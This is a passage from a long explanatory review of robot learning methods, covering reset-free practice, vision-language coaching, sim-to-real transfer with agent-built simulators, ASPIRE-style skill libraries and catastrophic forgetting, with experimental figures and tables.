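In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times. In 21 of these cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it couldn't separate objects, and in two an object had ended up out of reach. The robot needed help every 12 minutes on average, and its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. This was much less work than resetting the table after every attempt, but someone still had to stay nearby.

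Other reset-free systems need less help. In *Tether*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a robot arm for 26 hours with five interventions, which took about a minute in total. Their system starts from ten demonstrations of each task and adjusts the recorded movements to fit the objects' new positions. It favours tasks with few successes so far, which applies the idea of novelty to whole tasks. If the chosen task isn't possible yet, a vision-language model plans other tasks that lead up to it. For instance, the robot may have to put an object on a shelf before it can practise moving it off.

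Tether's robot produced more than 1,000 successful recordings, and policies trained on them did about as well as those trained on human demonstrations. People intervened in 0.26% of its attempts, compared with 6.6% of FIND's. The two robots used different objects and policies, so the gap doesn't show that Tether's algorithm is better. Liang and colleagues also designed Tether's tasks so that even a failed attempt would usually leave the robot with something to do. Tether's rule would have the same trouble with a glued cube, since the number of successes for that task would stay at zero.

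Reset-free practice suits tasks that can undo each other. A robot can alternate between loading and unloading a dishwasher, but it can't uncrack an egg. The main alternative is to automate the reset. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write programs that reset the scene, aiming for programs that work in 50 consecutive episodes. Dong and colleagues point out that such programs only cover situations their writers anticipated.

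Fang and colleagues acknowledge that FIND depends on a fixed list of tasks, on pairs of tasks that are reversible or compatible, and on a model that can already do the tasks some of the time. People also recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in total. FIND chose when to practise stacking, but people had decided that stacking was worth learning and had shown the robot how to do it. Unlike Sutton's baby with the toys, FIND chooses only among exercises that people have set.

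Some systems propose their own tasks. Dong and colleagues describe AutoRT, in which a model suggested tasks for a fleet of real robots based on what each robot's cameras saw, subject to written safety rules. The recordings were more varied than earlier data sets that people had designed. FIND, by contrast, uses a fixed list of tasks so that the robot only receives instructions its model can follow. A future version could add tasks as the robot's abilities grew, but it would need a better way to recognise impossible ones.

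### CoachSI: choosing the next step

Tao, Zhang and colleagues found in *CoachSI* (November 2026) that robot models often stop partway through a long task even when they have the skills to finish it, a problem that more practice on weak tasks may not solve. A robot told to warm a croissant, for example, may put it in the pan and then never turn on the stove. Once a robot had stalled, it made no further progress in 97% of continued attempts.

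In CoachSI, a vision-language model coaches the robot. It uses the camera images to pick the next unfinished step from a prepared list, and the robot receives that step as its instruction. If the attempt succeeds, the system replaces the step-by-step instructions in the recording with the original instruction, such as "warm the croissant". It then trains the robot model on these recordings so that the robot can do the whole task without a coach. Physical Intelligence did something similar with its air fryer, but with a person as the coach.

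All of CoachSI's experiments ran in a simulator, RoboCasa365. On 18 long household tasks, the robot's uncoached success rate rose from 47.4% to 56.8% after training with a coach that used only camera images. It rose to 59.3% when the coach read the positions of objects directly from the simulator, which a real robot couldn't do. The rate rose to 51.9% after training on the same amount of data from the robot's own uncoached successes, and to 49.4% after training on extra human demonstrations.

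The comparison with uncoached practice is the most relevant to FIND. A robot that practises alone and keeps only its successes learns mostly from situations it can already handle. With coaching, a third of the successes began in situations where the robot had failed alone. FIND can give more attempts to a task the robot does poorly, but the extra attempts help little if nearly all of them fail in the same way.

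| | FIND | CoachSI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real robot arm | Simulator |
| Tasks | Eight, fixed by people | 18, fixed by the benchmark |
| What the vision-language model chooses | Which tasks are possible | The next step, from a prepared list |
| Who judges success | The vision-language model | The simulator |
| Who restores the scene | Usually nobody, sometimes a person | The simulator |
| Earlier human data | 50 demonstrations per task | The benchmark's demonstrations, which also supplied 80% of the new training samples |
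| What training changes | A small correction network | The part of the robot model that predicts future video |

CoachSI kept the part of the model that produces actions frozen, so the robot learned what should happen next but no new movements. Naming the correct step made a stalled robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it, but the gain was 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%. Most stalled attempts therefore stayed stalled even with the right instruction. These results only partly support Tao and colleagues' conclusion that robot models already have the skills for long tasks and only need someone to tell them the next step.

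To work outside simulation, CoachSI would need a judge like FIND's to decide which coached attempts to keep. It would also need a way to restore the kitchen after each long task, and many of those tasks have no convenient opposite task that would undo them.

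## Practising in a simulator that the agent builds: Cléo

A simulator can score attempts and restore the scene, as CoachSI's did, but it can also run many attempts at once. FIND's arm needed six hours for 456 attempts, whereas 456 simulated copies of the arm could make the same number in under a minute, even at real-time speed. Jang (2021), in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, lists further advantages familiar to robotics teams. Simulated experiments are easier to reproduce, the learning robot can't hurt anyone, and nobody has to maintain thousands of machines that wear down at different rates.

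But people usually have to build the simulation. A physics engine such as MuJoCo computes how bodies move, but RL also needs code that defines the task, computes the reward and resets the scene, according to Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning*. In Cléo, a system from December 2026, an AI agent does this work. If an agent could build a simulation whenever it met a new task, it would matter much less that RL works best in simulation.

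### From simulated physics to a real robot

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what happens. The Stanford notes write it as a mismatch between two functions:

x_{t+1} = f_sim(x_t, u_t, e) in the simulator

x_{t+1} = f_real(x_t, u_t) in the world

Here x_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings, u_t is the command to the motors, and e is a list of physical parameters such as mass and friction. Nobody knows the right values of e exactly, and a policy that trains with one set of values may depend on them. *Domain randomisation* therefore trains the policy on a range of values. It looks for the weights θ that maximise

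E_{e ~ p(e)} [ E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π_θ, e] ]

The inner expectation is the policy's average total reward when the simulator uses the parameters e. The outer expectation averages this reward over parameters drawn from p(e), a distribution the developers choose.

Suppose a robot lifts a plate weighing 4.8 newtons (about half a kilogram) by pinching it between two fingertips. If each fingertip presses with force F and the friction coefficient is μ, the grip holds when 2μF ≥ 4.8, so F must be at least 2.4/μ. The developers draw μ uniformly from 0.4 to 0.8. They give a reward of 1 for a lifted plate, minus a small penalty for pressing harder. A policy that can't sense friction will settle on 6 newtons, which is just enough at μ = 0.4, and will never drop a simulated plate. But the real plates are greasy, with μ = 0.2, so they need 12 newtons and the robot drops every one.

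A wider range helps only up to a point. If μ can be as low as 0.1, a safe grip on the most slippery plates takes 24 newtons. If plates crack above 15 newtons, no single force works for all of them. At 15 newtons, the robot would hold about 91% of the simulated plates but press the driest ones five times as hard as necessary.

The policy can do better if it estimates the friction while it acts. A 2026 Stanford lecture describes this method for walking robots. A teacher policy trains by RL with information that only the simulator has, such as the terrain and the friction underfoot. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the recent history of its joint angles and motion sensor readings, which a real robot also has. If a foot slides further than usual, for example, the floor is probably slippery.

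None of this helps if the simulator leaves out an effect. If it cannot represent grease building up on the fingertips from one plate to the next, no value of e makes f_sim match f_real.

### Why walking transfers better than handling

Walking is the main success of this approach. In 2025, the robotics company Figure used RL to train a simulated humanoid to walk (Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*). Figure said that it gathered years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours, and that its real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Lee says the strategy doesn't work as well for many other tasks.

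One likely reason is that a walking policy mostly has to deal with the ground and the robot's own body, which its makers can measure. The next step can also often correct a small error in the last one. A robot that handles objects constantly meets new shapes and surfaces, and an error of a few millimetres can make it fail.

Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, call this the "last centimeter gap". They trained a policy to pick up objects in a simulator that treats everything as rigid, with domain randomisation, and tested it on a real arm. When they raised the table by 6 mm, the arm lifted the object in only 36.7% of trials, and a safety stop halted it in 53.3%. They then fitted a gripper that gives way under pressure, without changing the policy. Lifts rose to 63.3% and safety stops fell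 to 16.7%. The simulation had never included the softer gripper, so the improvement came from the hardware absorbing an error that the policy had not learned to correct.

Soft objects are harder still to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a plate, but a T-shirt can bend anywhere, so whoever builds the simulator has to approximate it with a mesh of small pieces and guess how stiff they are and how they rub together. Recap's laundry robots avoided this problem by practising on real shirts. The trick of wiggling a caught Ethernet plug also came from practice on a real socket. A simulated robot could have found it only if the simulated plug caught in much the same way.

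Being able to make many attempts in simulation doesn't always remove the need for human guidance. *From Simulation to Reality*, a dissertation on an open set of tools for this kind of training, reports transfers across six robot platforms within weeks. But a well-designed reward wasn't enough to teach two simulated robot hands to play the piano. They could learn pieces from sheet music once experts had marked which finger should play each note.

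### How Cléo divides the work

Coding agents can already control robots directly. In *OpenRUA* (2026), an agent gets a terminal on the robot's computer, some documentation and a few starter tools, and treats the robot much like an unfamiliar software project. It writes programs, runs them and revises them when they fail. Such *robot-use agents* are flexible but slow, because the robot has to wait while a large model reasons. During simulated walking, for example, GPT-6 Astra's calls took about 40 seconds each.

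*Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) moves the reasoning to the development stage. Its *robot-dev agent* builds a simulated environment for a task, generates data in it and trains a policy on the data. It repeats this cycle without human direction until it has a policy for the real robot. The agent can work slowly because the robot itself runs only the fast policy. The agent uses no human demonstrations of the task.

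*DemoFoundry* (2026) is one of several related systems from autumn 2026 that show what such steps can involve. It gives a GPT-6 Astra agent a picture of the scene, the camera's calibration, a description of the robot and an instruction. The agent reconstructs the objects that matter for the task and places them in a simulator with a model of the robot. It then writes a program that does the task, using ready-made tools for finding grasps and planning movements, and corrects the program after trial runs. The program looks up the objects' current positions, so it still works when the system moves them at random. Each run becomes a new demonstration, and a generative model makes the video look realistic.

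The demonstrator here is a program that can look up the exact position of every object, while the policy that learns from it will have to rely on cameras. Small errors can compound, as they do when a robot copies a person, but they are far easier to correct. The simulator can move the plate a centimetre to the left as often as necessary, and the program can supply the correction each time, whereas DAgger needs a human expert to keep providing corrections.

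Other systems differ mainly in what they start from. *ARSTAG* (2026) starts from a single photograph of a tabletop and an instruction, and checks that the robot can physically carry out the movements before using them as training data. Le Fil Robotique's *RSR à base d'agents* (2026) describes Agentic RSR, which starts from a video of the workspace and a description of the task. Its loop includes runs on the real robot as well as the reconstruction and training.

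That last feature may matter more than the quality of the first simulation. An agent that only trains inside the simulator will keep improving its grip on simulated plates that have the wrong friction. If it finds out that the real plates slipped, it can change the simulator's friction and train again.

*Cléo* describes the resulting policies as "fast, agile, reactive, precise, and forceful" on tasks that involve quick reactions, precise handling or the coordination of several arms. If the policies are reliable, they are a considerable advance on agents that have to think between movements. But judging whether Cléo works better than Recap or FIND requires success rates over many real trials and the number of hours people spend on each new task.

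Agents that practise in simulators they build don't need recorded human demonstrations of each new task, but they still rely on human knowledge. People wrote the physics engines these agents use, and a model that can program a simulation has learned to do so largely from human code.

### Will robots follow language models?

Vedder expects simulated practice to become the second stage of robot training, as RL did for language models. Between 2019 and 2023, developers trained ever larger models to predict text from the web. They then began to select better text and pay people to write more of it. Since 2024 they have added RL, which lets a model reason at length and then scores its answer. Vedder says most training computation now goes into RL.

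According to Vedder, imitation left language models with bad habits, such as guessing confidently. When a model lacks the answer, a confident guess is better text prediction than an admission of ignorance, because it usually has more in common with the right answer. RL penalises the guess when it is wrong. Robot models have similar trouble with reliability, and Vedder thinks they are still somewhere in the first two stages, "science rich and data poor". Vedder predicts with high confidence that the winning method will be to reconstruct real scenes in a conventional simulator, train a policy there by RL and then run it on the real robot.

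The best support for this forecast comes from World Labs, which has a commercial interest in the idea. Its *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes rebuilding one real task as thousands of simulated variations, which differ in appearance, clutter, physics and the robot's starting state. World Labs claims that robots learned complex handling this way with no real-world training data and then worked reliably for hours. It also claims that results in its simulations predict which policies will succeed on real robots.

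The comparison with language models is weak because a robot simulator, unlike a proof checker, is only approximately right. RL is very good at finding whatever earns a reward, including movements that work only because of an error in the simulated physics. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, makes this objection to research by Chen, Xie and their collaborators, whose coding agents write both the simulations and the reward functions. In O'Shei's example, the agent varies the shape of a disposal box and rewrites the reward when a simulated arm fails to drop a syringe into it. A policy trained this way fits the simulator's assumptions but may not fit the looseness in a real robot's gears or the noise in its sensors.

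### The big world argument

Sutton and Javed object more generally that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. They call this the *big world hypothesis*. An agent's knowledge of the world is therefore always a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as it moves around. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton gives the friction and wear in a robot's motors as an example of what synthetic data misses, and calls any simulation of the world "microscopic".

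Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, with some further training for the real world, and that this had worked well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers must have built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads and fixed them, so the engineers were learning from the real world on the system's behalf. Javed also asked who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers went on holiday.

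Agents like Cléo weaken this part of the argument, because a coding agent can write and repair simulations while the engineers are away. Javed's harder example is a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. Javed argues that synthetic data could teach it to do this only if human experts had first worked out what data to generate. An agent could learn some of what it needs from the published physics of sound, but it would have to send the drone into a particular cluttered warehouse to find out how echoes behave there.

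Vedder's side has a good answer to the claim that simulators are too small, because a simulator for loading a dishwasher needs only a rack, some plates and a reasonable range of friction. The walking robots show that a rough model of the right things can be enough. Every simulation leaves something out, as the big world argument establishes, but the omission may not matter for a given task.

Sutton and Javed can reply that nobody knows in advance which omissions will matter. The developers in the plate example had no reason to think of grease until the plates fell. Conditions also change after training, as motors wear and the household buys heavier plates. An agent could rebuild its simulation each time, but it would then be learning from real experience throughout its use, as Sutton and Javed recommend.

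They don't object to simulation itself. Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves", meaning models that an agent learns from its own experience and keeps correcting. Cléo partly meets this standard because the agent builds the environment, but it does so from physics that people have already worked out, and the fast policy goes to the robot at the end of development. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often the simulator should be corrected with real-world data, and whether a conventional physics engine can be corrected enough. Occasional corrections may well be enough for rigid objects on a table. The case for constant learning is stronger for worn machinery, soft materials and especially people, whose behaviour no physics engine predicts.

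### Does practice in a home-made simulator count?

The strong claim excludes simulation because people build the simulators and because simulated attempts don't reveal how the world works. The first reason largely doesn't apply when the agent builds its own simulator. It would be odd to count the practice itself against the agent, since a person who plans a difficult move in their head before trying it also uses a model of the world.

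The second reason still holds. A simulated robot can discover a new way to stack plates, because the method follows from the shapes and forces in the program, but it can't discover that the real plates are greasy. Practice in a simulator can therefore produce new skills, but new facts about the world have to come from outside it. This resembles Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world.

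The loop must therefore include a measurement of how often the policy succeeds at the real task, under the conditions in which people will use it. Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of simulated attempts and in 14 of 20 real ones. After only twenty trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, but even that range shows that the simulator overstated the success rate. World Labs claims to predict real success from simulation, but only real trials can confirm the predictions.

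A success rate tells the agent that something is wrong but not what to change. For that it needs recordings of what the real robot did. It can then look for the parameters that best reproduce them, by minimising

Σ_t ‖f_sim(x_t, u_t, e) − x_{t+1}‖²

where the states and commands come from the real robot. In the plate example, one careful test would do. If the robot slowly loosens its grip and the plate begins to slip at 12 newtons, then μ = 2.4/12 = 0.2, and the agent can train again with a range that includes greasy plates.

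In real trials, unlike in simulation, something has to judge each attempt, clear up after it and prevent damage. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents improve policies directly on real robots. In a separate first stage, they write the reset programs and the code that checks for success and enforces safety limits, and they revise all of it after people have assessed how well it works. People do this assessment once per task instead of once per attempt. The agents then run their own experiments on tasks such as inserting a pin, and reach a given level of performance sooner when they have more robots. An agent like Cléo would need far fewer real trials if its simulations were good, but it would still need some equivalent of the first stage for each new kind of task, unless it could reuse code from earlier ones.

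## A growing library of written robot skills: ASPIRE

A coding agent with a skill library can reuse code from earlier tasks. When one of its robot programs works, the agent saves the useful part with a note on when to use it. The language model's weights never change, so whatever the system learns is in files that people can read and correct, and that another model can use.

### The precedent in Minecraft

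*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early example, built for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft better tools. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the character's situation and wrote a program for it. A second copy of GPT-4 checked whether the program had worked, and the first used that result and any error messages to revise it. The system saved successful programs in the library and looked up the five most relevant ones for each new task.

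In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as comparable agents. The library made little difference at first. With it, Voyager needed six rounds to make a wooden tool, compared with seven without it. An iron tool took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the full system made a diamond tool, and it did so in one of three runs. In a new world, Voyager completed each of four unfamiliar tasks in an average of 18 to 21 rounds with the library, compared with 26 to 36 without. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed at all four tasks on its own but completed three of them at least once when it could use Voyager's library.

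Voyager chose its own tasks, as Sutton wants a learner to do. It sometimes proposed impossible ones, such as crafting a copper sword. But it operated in Minecraft, which is a simulation, and it had ready-made commands for moving and crafting.

### From a failed program to a stored skill

ASPIRE, a 2026 system from NVIDIA and university researchers, applies the idea to robots. The agent writes programs from a fixed set of commands for locating objects, planning movements and gripping (Lu, Wu and colleagues, *ASPIRE*, 2026). The system records a *trace* of every command, with its inputs, outputs and often a camera image. When a program fails, the agent can search the trace for the command that went wrong. According to *Encore* (2026), these traces also contain rules written by people, such as how far the gripper must close before it counts as having missed the object.

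In one simulated household task, a mobile robot has to drive to a table and pick up a radio. TechTalks' *How Nvidia’s ASPIRE framework accelerates robot programming with self-improving AI* (2026) describes a program that failed because it sent the robot too close to the table's edge, inside a safety margin that the collision-avoidance software keeps clear. The agent changed the navigation, whereas an engineer who saw only the outcome might have blamed the cameras and changed how the program searched for the radio. The new program tried approaches at 45, 90 and 180 degrees until it found one that stayed outside the margin, and the robot picked up the radio.

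The agent then saved the repair as a general routine. Entries in the library have four parts, which for the radio would be roughly these:

| Part of the entry | Content for the radio |
|---|---|
| Problem | The planner rejects a position beside a table because it is inside the safety margin |
| When to apply | The robot can locate the object but can't drive to it |
| Repair | Code that tries other directions of approach |
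| Origin | The task of picking up the radio |

Before a proposed skill is added to the library, a second agent, the verifier, must reproduce the success on the original task using only the written proposal. If ordinary debugging fails, an *evolutionary search* generates several repairs, tests them and develops the most promising ones further.

Tests on office work, programming and science suggest that skills need this kind of checking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, found that human-written skills raised AI agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting a task, they did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills, partly because some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. In *Skill∞* (2026), by contrast, the success rate was 60.7% with automatically refined skills, 56.4% with human-written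 skills and 45.5% with none.

For most of its simulated tests, ASPIRE practised a task on 15 to 25 layouts, wrote one program and ran it on layouts it hadn't practised on. The LIBERO-Pro benchmark consists of standard tabletop tasks with the objects moved or the instruction changed. On 60 of these tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 72% of trials using the language model Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 13% for the robot model π0.5 and 18% for CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent introduced in *CaP-X* (2026). On the radio task, the success rate was 88% for ASPIRE, 56% for CaP-Agent0 and 36% for a program written by human experts.

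CaP-Agent0 wrote a new program for each layout and could retry, but it didn't practise each task beforehand as ASPIRE did. These results therefore show the benefit of practice more than that of a library. ASPIRE's practice took about 200 simulated attempts per task. If each attempt took a minute, a real robot would need more than three hours per task, plus the time to reset the scene.

### Does the library compound?

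Lu and colleagues tested the library more directly by letting ASPIRE practise on up to 90 short simulated tasks and then giving it 20 long ones it had never tried. The long tasks combined several steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. The agent wrote one program for each and could not debug it.

| Short tasks practised | Success on unseen long tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% |
| 25 | 13.7% |
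| 50 | 21.5% |
| 90 | 30.5% |

CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 3.8% of trials, so the paper's headline comparison is 31% against 4%. The first row of the table is a better control because it shows ASPIRE's agent with an empty library. Its 4.7% success rate is close to CaP-Agent0's, which suggests that nearly all of ASPIRE's lead on these tasks came from the stored skills. The agent applied earlier learning to new tasks, though within one simulator.

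The library's benefit kept growing as short tasks were added, but at a slowing rate. The first 25 tasks added 0.36 percentage points each, the next 25 added 0.31 and the last 40 added 0.23. The experiment doesn't measure whether the ninetieth task took less practice than the first, so it can't show compounding in the strict sense, where each new skill makes later ones easier to learn.

The gains were also uneven. With the full library, six of the 20 long tasks accounted for about 86% of all successes, and ten had none. As the number of source tasks rose from 50 to 90, the success rate increased on seven long tasks but fell on eight. On one version of the stove task, it fell from 68% to 26%.

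Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each figure depends on a single program. In three practice runs on opening a middle drawer, each starting with an empty library, Opus 4.6 produced programs that succeeded in 0%, 100% and 0% of trials. Averages over ten tasks varied much less, from 59% to 67%, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 4.7% to 30.5%.

Bad advice may be another cause. The verifier checks a skill once, on the task it came from, and nobody checks it again as the library grows. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some skills may become outdated or misleading for new tasks. A later system called Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real keeps a change only if it passes a check across several tasks. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), it succeeded in 95.0% of trials on 22 simulated tasks, compared with 75.5% for ASPIRE. The two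 systems differ in other ways, so the stricter check may not be the reason.

Skills learned later can also help with earlier tasks. In a run with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, the agent returned to five long tasks it had done poorly on, this time with the full library. Success on two drawer tasks rose from 0% to 52% and 72%. Two other tasks improved by 20 and 8 percentage points, and the fifth, putting a mug in a microwave, stayed at 0%. Average success on all 20 tasks rose from 74.6% to 82.2%.

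This result is weaker evidence for the library, because the agent also got more time to debug the five tasks. A fair control would give it the same extra time without the new skills. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of web-browsing agents in which the gains from such additions could disappear once the agent without them was allowed more steps. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems that built libraries of mathematical tools and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned, although better results had been reported for both.

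Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, ran the missing kind of control experiment on their own similar system. Their agents worked through 330 simulated tasks with and without a library, and had the same time per task either way. The library added an average of 12 percentage points where a model succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without it. It added only 3 points below that range, where models rarely reused what they had saved, and 0.9 points above it, where there was little left to gain.

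In one of these tasks, the robot had to put a Rubik's Cube and a banana in a bowl. Without the library, the model Kimi K3 wrote a program that brought the gripper's fingers down on top of the banana, and the robot failed in all ten trials. With the library, Kimi K3 reused a skill from an earlier banana task to find the fruit's long axis and pinch across it, and the robot succeeded in all ten trials.

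But agents also passed on mistakes. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.9% of trials with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that another model had written. So whether a library helped depended on its contents.

### Three tasks on a real robot

Lu and colleagues then tested whether skills from simulation would help on a real robot with a different body and different commands. The simulation programs would not run on that robot, so the agent used the skills as written advice while it debugged new programs. The number of tokens the language model processed measures how much work the debugging took.

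| Task | Success without skills | Success with skills | Tokens without skills | Tokens with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20/20 | 20/20 | 8.65 million | 5.11 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13/20 | 19/20 | 61.94 million | 6.58 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0/20 | 11/20 | 334.92 million | 81.67 million |

The agent scored 0/20 on the drawer task because it used up its budget without producing a working program. With the skills, it produced one using about a quarter of the tokens, and the can task took about a tenth.

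Written advice may transfer from simulation to a real robot more easily than a trained policy, since advice to approach a table from another side works regardless of friction. The model that uses the advice can also differ from the one that wrote it. In a longer demonstration of clearing a table, NVIDIA used Claude Opus 4.6 in simulation and GPT-5.5 on the real robot.

Still, the 20 trials in each cell tested only one program, and the middle-drawer runs in simulation show how much programs can differ. Several independent debugging runs per task would make the comparison much stronger. The researchers also supplied a stored skill matching each task, so these tests don't measure how well the agent would find the right skill in a large library.

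Other groups have found similar benefits on real robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test on a real arm in which average task completion rose from 27.5% without skills to 78.75% with a full skill hierarchy. The same survey describes RATs, a system whose agents propose their own practice tasks and save the functions that work, though its library comes from simulated practice.

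ASPIRE's fixed commands limit what it can learn. If no command measures force, for example, the agent can't write a program that detects by touch whether a plate has caught on the rack. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loosen this limit with RAX, which gives the agent sensor readings and low-level controllers but no ready-made actions such as grasping. People still set the chores, such as moving boxes and tucking in chairs, but a real mobile robot practised them in separate sessions and saved a program for each. It then reused these programs in a tidying job that involved more than six objects.

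### Learning to turn a Rubik's Cube

ASPIRE tested learning on a real robot with a Rubik's Cube and two arms with soft grippers. GPT-6 Astra controlled the arms directly instead of writing a program in advance. It had to work out the colours on all six faces, get a list of moves from a conventional solving program, and carry them out without dropping the cube. It wrote down what it learned, such as how to support two layers while turning the third and how to recover when the cube slipped.

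| Episode | Result | Duration | Completed turns | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsolved | 50 min 54 s | 3 | 16 min 58 s |
| 2 | Solved | 39 min | 5 | 7 min 48 s |
| 3 | Solved | 77 min 10 s | 25 | 3 min 5 s |

The estimated cost per turn also fell, from $16.85 to $2.89. Turning one layer of a cube with two grippers is a difficult physical skill, and nobody demonstrated the movements to the robot. This is a clear success, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot improved fivefold.

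The time per turn is an episode's duration divided by its number of turns. Each episode includes some fixed work, such as inspecting the faces, and longer episodes spread that time over more turns. A robot that always took 47 minutes to get started and then 1.2 minutes per turn would match the first and third episodes almost exactly without learning anything. But it would have needed 53 minutes for the second episode, which took 39, and 47 minutes is implausibly long for an inspection. The robot therefore probably did learn something, though three episodes are too few to estimate how much.

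The second cube was also unusually easy. Most scrambled positions need 17 or 18 turns, so a cube that took only five was probably close to solved at the start.

All three episodes took place in one session with GPT-6 Astra, so the model's input could still have contained much of the first episode when the third began. The researchers also ran no comparison without the saved notes. They could test whether the notes contain the skill by starting two new sessions a week later, one with the notes and one without.

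People also did a good deal of the work. An operator scrambled the cube, reset the scene between episodes and wrote guidance that included general rules and likely failures. Lu and colleagues say that ASPIRE is "not yet a fully autonomous real-world lifelong learner".

### How much of the ability is in the library?

Lu and colleagues also ran ASPIRE with twelve different language models on ten LIBERO-Pro tasks with the objects moved. Each model had the same commands and practice procedure, started with an empty library, and ran without evolutionary search. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 56% of trials at a cost of about $24 per task, and its successor Opus 5.5 succeeded in 99% at about $18. The small model GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 15%, and Kimi K3, the best model with public weights, in 78%.

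The rise from 56% to 99% came from a better language model, which Anthropic had trained for general use, and not from anything ASPIRE had learned earlier. Voyager also depended on its language model. In 2023, it found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5.

The stronger models were better at changing their approach. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a book under a shelf that was too low for a hand holding the book upright. The human demonstrator tilted the book and slid it in. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck. Opus 5.5 used a method that a recording of the human solution would not have taught it. It knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf. This worked in 68% of trials, and in 100% after evolutionary search.

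In the paper's other runs on the same ten tasks, the agent could also carry over skills from other tasks in the benchmark. Comparing the runs shows what a library adds for strong models.

| Model | Library empty at the start | Skills carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 97.0% |

Most of Opus 5's gain came from one task, pushing a plate to the stove, where its success rate rose from 14% to 88%. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse with the library, but the difference is well within the range of chance. This fits SEAR's finding that a library adds little once a model succeeds more than 80% of the time. Opus 5.5 has almost no room to improve on these ten tasks, so the library might still help it on harder ones.

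An agent's performance depends on its method as well as its model. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) ran ASPIRE's public code with a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and compared it with the paper's own method, in which the agent writes a program that models the world before writing the skill. With the same model and at about the same cost, the paper's method did better on all eight groups of LIBERO-Pro tasks.

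The evidence so far suggests that most of ASPIRE's ability comes from the frozen language model and the loop of testing and repair that people built around it. The library can add a lot when the model is weaker or can't practise a task first, as in the rise from 4.7% to 30.5%. But much of what the library stores is general advice about grasping and searching, which a better model may not need.

General training cannot teach a model facts about a particular place, such as where the furniture stands in one house. In the RAX experiments, after a mobile robot hit a cabinet, the agent added a check to its program for enough room before every turn of the base. A stronger model might have thought of this check without the collision, but it would still have had to find out where the cabinet was.

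## Keeping earlier skills while learning new ones

When ASPIRE adds a file to its library, the older files stay unchanged. But training a network on a new skill can weaken earlier ones, because the network uses the same weights for nearly everything it does. For example, a robot that learns to load wine glasses may get worse at loading plates. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

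### Why new training overwrites old skills

A gradient step reduces the error on the new data, L_new, by changing the weights θ slightly:

θ′ = θ − η∇L_new(θ)

Here η is the step size. The old task doesn't appear in this rule, but its error changes too, by approximately

L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the old error falls too, which is called transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the old error rises. Suppose plates need a firm grip and glasses a light one, and the two grips share some network weights. Each training step that lightens the grip on glasses also loosens the grip on plates, and the new data contain no examples of dropped plates to correct this.

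To measure forgetting, let a_{t,i} be the success rate on task i after the robot has trained on task t, and let T be the number of tasks. The forgetting of an old task is its best past success minus its final success:

F_i = max(a_{i,i}, …, a_{T−1,i}) − a_{T,i}

The overall figure is the average of F_i over the T − 1 old tasks. If a robot once loaded plates successfully 80% of the time and now succeeds 35% of the time, its forgetting on that task is 45 percentage points. If its only other old task fell from 60% to 55%, the average is 25 points. A robot that never learned a task can't forget it, so the average means little without the final success rate.

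### Forgetting in robot models

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) tested forgetting in the kitchen simulator that CoachSI also used. The researchers trained a robot model, GR00T N1.5, on demonstrations in four phases. The first covered 65 short, single-skill tasks, such as opening a drawer. Each later phase used only data for 20 new, longer tasks.

| After phase | Short tasks | 2–3 stages | 4–5 stages | 6 or more stages |
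|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | | | |
| 2 | 13.9% | 24.5% | | |
| 3 | 13.9% | 4.8% | 11.3% | |
| 4 | 10.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.3% |

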